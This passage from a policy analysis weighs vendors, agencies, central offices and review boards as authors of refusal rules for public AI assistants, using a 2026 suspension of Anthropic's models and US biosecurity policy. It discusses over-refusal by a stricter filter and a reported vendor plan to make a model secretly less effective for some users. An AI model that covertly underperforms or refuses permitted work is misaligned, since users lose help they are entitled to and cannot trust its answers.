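Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

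According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

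Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling the problem minor. But Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, told PBS that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter against the order. OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

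The order was about hacking, but it stopped every use of the models. A geological survey whose chatbot ran on Fable 5 would have had to switch models or stop answering questions about arsenic for almost three weeks. The order also led to a stricter filter, so over-refusal continued after the restrictions ended.

A central office is much slower at writing a standing policy, and it can lose the people who know how. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* reported that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of the Biden administration. After President Trump returned to office, at times nobody there worked only on that subject. A revised policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA was due in August 2025 but still hadn't been published a year later. It has since been published, but it leaves Congress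 to deal with privately funded buyers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Even a well-staffed office has limited reach. The Inquirer also reported that OpenAI found that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, seem to lack the safeguards of American ones.

### Review boards after the May 2025 order

The government has also been rebuilding its system for reviewing risky biological research. On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also ordered agencies to end funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*, which makes a germ or toxin more hazardous.

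The science office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The new policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results. These include helping a germ spread, resist treatment or infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct one. The last would probably cover repeating the 1918 influenza work. Scientists must decide whether a project might meet this description and certify their answer in writing. If it might, a committee at their institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single new government-wide review body then advises the agency that would fund the work. A scientist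 or institution that certifies falsely can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Research that officials suspended under the 2025 order stays suspended until agencies have issued guidance and the new reviews are in place.

Funding agencies had until 18 October to set up the new body. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It should normally finish a review within 90 days, or 30 for urgent cases. It can also audit up to a quarter of the certificates in which scientists say the rules do not apply to them.

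There is a good case for a board because its members do not own the data or sell the model, they can come from several fields, and the public can see what they recommend. Some people want more independence than the policy provides. The Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) argues that such an agency should be separate from any department that funds or promotes the research, as in other risky fields such as air travel and nuclear power. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* calls for an independent commission, rather than NIH, to have the final say on risky grants. It supports the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill that would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. A committee sent the bill to the full U.S. Senate in September 2025.

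For now, the new body can only make recommendations, much like the older biosecurity board, whose advice on the H5N1 papers was not binding. The policy also provides no appeal. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, calls the policy "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion.

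The policy would not cover an agency assistant's answers, because it exempts purely computational research unless that research involves countries, institutions or people on the government's list of concern. The fields of expertise it lists for the board do not include AI, although members may add others. Because each review can take up to 90 days, a board could only rule in advance on categories of request.

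### Who hears appeals over withheld records

None of the four candidates gives the public a way to appeal an assistant's refusal, but several bodies under American records law show how such appeals might work.

The Office of Government Information Services, part of the National Archives, mediates between agencies and people whose FOIA requests have failed. Using it costs little, but it cannot order an agency to release anything. Federal judges can order a release, but a lawsuit takes time and money, and judges usually defer to officials on classified information.

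Anyone who asks an agency to declassify a document and loses an appeal within the agency can take the case to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several departments. The panel can overrule the agency, whose head may then appeal to the president. It has released at least part of most documents it has reviewed, which suggests that agencies left to themselves withhold too much. But people appeal the decisions they consider worst, so these documents may not be typical. A case can also take years.

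Some states decide appeals faster. Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records normally has to decide an appeal within 30 days, and its decisions bind state and local agencies unless a court overturns them. The office is a good model for assistants because it is separate from the agencies it reviews, works to a deadline and can order a remedy.

### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Legal authority | Knowledge of the data | Knowledge of the model | Speed | Accountability and appeal |
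|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Controls its own product; has no duty to publish | Poor | The best | Days to weeks | Answers to customers; no public appeal |
| Agency | Decides what to publish, within the law | The best | Poor, unless it runs tests | Probably weeks | Answers to Congress and the courts for its data; no appeal against a chatbot's refusal |
| Central office | Export controls and classification | Poor | Some, through government testers | Hours for an order, a year or more for a policy | Answers to the president and Congress; may keep its reasons secret |
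| Review board | Usually advice only, unless Congress gives it more | Depends on members | Depends on members | 30 to 90 days under the July policy | Yearly public report; no appeal under the July policy |

The agency should write the rule, since it knows the data and has the duty to publish it. But it should need outside approval for any category of request it wants its assistant to refuse, because it also has the strongest motive to hide its own failures. A review board could approve a short list of categories, using the vendor's evidence on what the model adds. The vendor would apply the list without extending it. A central office would keep its emergency powers, but its orders should name the dangerous use and expire after a few weeks unless the office publishes a reason to renew them.

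This arrangement depends on vendors' cooperation. GSA's current contract clause does not appear to stop a vendor from applying its own stricter rules, so an agency would have to negotiate a limit on such rules or choose another model.

### Three requests to a gene database

A chatbot on a public gene database that covers people, crops, bacteria and viruses might receive three requests about a gene from a dangerous virus. One user asks it to look up the gene's record. Another asks for a summary of what published papers have found about the gene. A third asks it to combine those papers and records into guidance for laboratory work.

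The lookup gives the user nothing they couldn't find with the database's own search box. The summary saves some reading. The laboratory guidance could add the most, because the assistant selects and combines the information.

| Rule-maker | Looking up the record | Summarising the findings | Combining sources into laboratory guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, using Anthropic's August rule | Perhaps passes it to a weaker model, which can still fetch the record | Probably passes it to a weaker model | Passes it to a weaker model, which may refuse |
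| Agency | Answers | Answers, with links to the papers | Declines for organisms on a published list |
| Central office | Answers, unless an emergency order has shut down the model | May refuse for listed organisms | Refuses for listed organisms |
| Review board | Answers | Answers | Refuses if the work could produce one of the seven banned results |

Only the first row follows a rule that somebody has applied to real users. The others are guesses based on how similar institutions behave.

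The vendor's rule sorts requests by subject, so it treats the lookup much like the laboratory guidance. It could also send a plant scientist who wanted help with harmless work on a tomato gene to a weaker model, because Anthropic still sent professional biology to its weaker models. The agency's rule sorts requests by the kind of help, which matches the likely uplift better. But if the agency applied the 2005 mapping guidelines literally, it would answer all three requests, since every source is public.

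A central office would probably use a list of dangerous organisms, because one rule would have to serve many agencies. A list is easy for a filter to apply but would miss a case like the mousepox experiment. The board's definition would catch that case because it is based on what the work might produce. But scientists find the definition hard to interpret, and the tests of refusal accuracy give little reason to think a model would do better.

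Under the best of these rules, an assistant would therefore answer every lookup and summary, and refuse laboratory guidance only for items on a short list, which the board could extend as new dangers appeared. A persistent user could still ask for 20 summaries and piece the guidance together. That would take more time and judgement than using one complete answer, so the refusal would still hinder them somewhat, though it would hinder an expert less.

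### Safeguards for any rule

The agency should publish the rule, whoever writes it. Users need to know which kinds of request the assistant declines, with an example of each, but not the exact wording that triggers the filter, which would help people evade it. GOV.UK Chat's developers keep its rules private, while Anthropic names the subjects it diverts. An agency could do at least as much as Anthropic and also name the official responsible.

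The assistant should also give a reason when it refuses. Anthropic promised to notify Fable 5 users when it blocked a request and sent it to another model. But Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's plan to make the model less effective for people using it to develop competing AI systems, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A public agency should never accept hidden limits of this kind, because people rely on its answers as official information. A short reason such as "laboratory guidance on a listed virus" is enough to explain the refusal to an honest user while revealing very little to an attacker.

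A link to the dataset takes almost no effort to include and is probably the most useful safeguard, because it gets the homeowner to the arsenic table even when the filter is wrong. The third request to the gene database needs more care. Much of an assistant's uplift may come from finding the right papers, so a refusal that included a perfect reading list would provide part of what it was meant to withhold. For that request, the assistant should link to the database's public search page and leave the user to choose the papers.

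The agency should log each refused question, the rule that applied and the version of the model, so that staff can find mistakes and see when a vendor's update starts blocking ordinary questions. A health agency's logs would be sensitive, because people ask about pregnancies, infections and overdoses. Anthropic initially kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around its safeguards. An agency could also keep refused questions for 30 days, remove identifying details, and publish monthly totals for each rule.

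Appeals need not take much staff time. In the earlier example, the health agency's filter wrongly refused about 1,000 questions a year. If users appealed one in 20 of those refusals, the agency would receive about one case a week. Somebody outside the team that runs the assistant should decide each case within a fixed period, such as Pennsylvania's 30 days. A successful appeal should change the rule for everyone, so that the reviewer judges the question and not the person who asked it. The agency would still have to check its logs for wrong refusals, because most people who get one will leave without appealing.

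Every rule also needs a review date. The July policy on biological research requires a review at least every four years, which is far too long for a chatbot whose refusals can change within weeks. An agency could review its rules every six months and whenever the vendor changes the model or its filters. A rule that nobody renews by its review date should lapse, and the assistant should start answering again.
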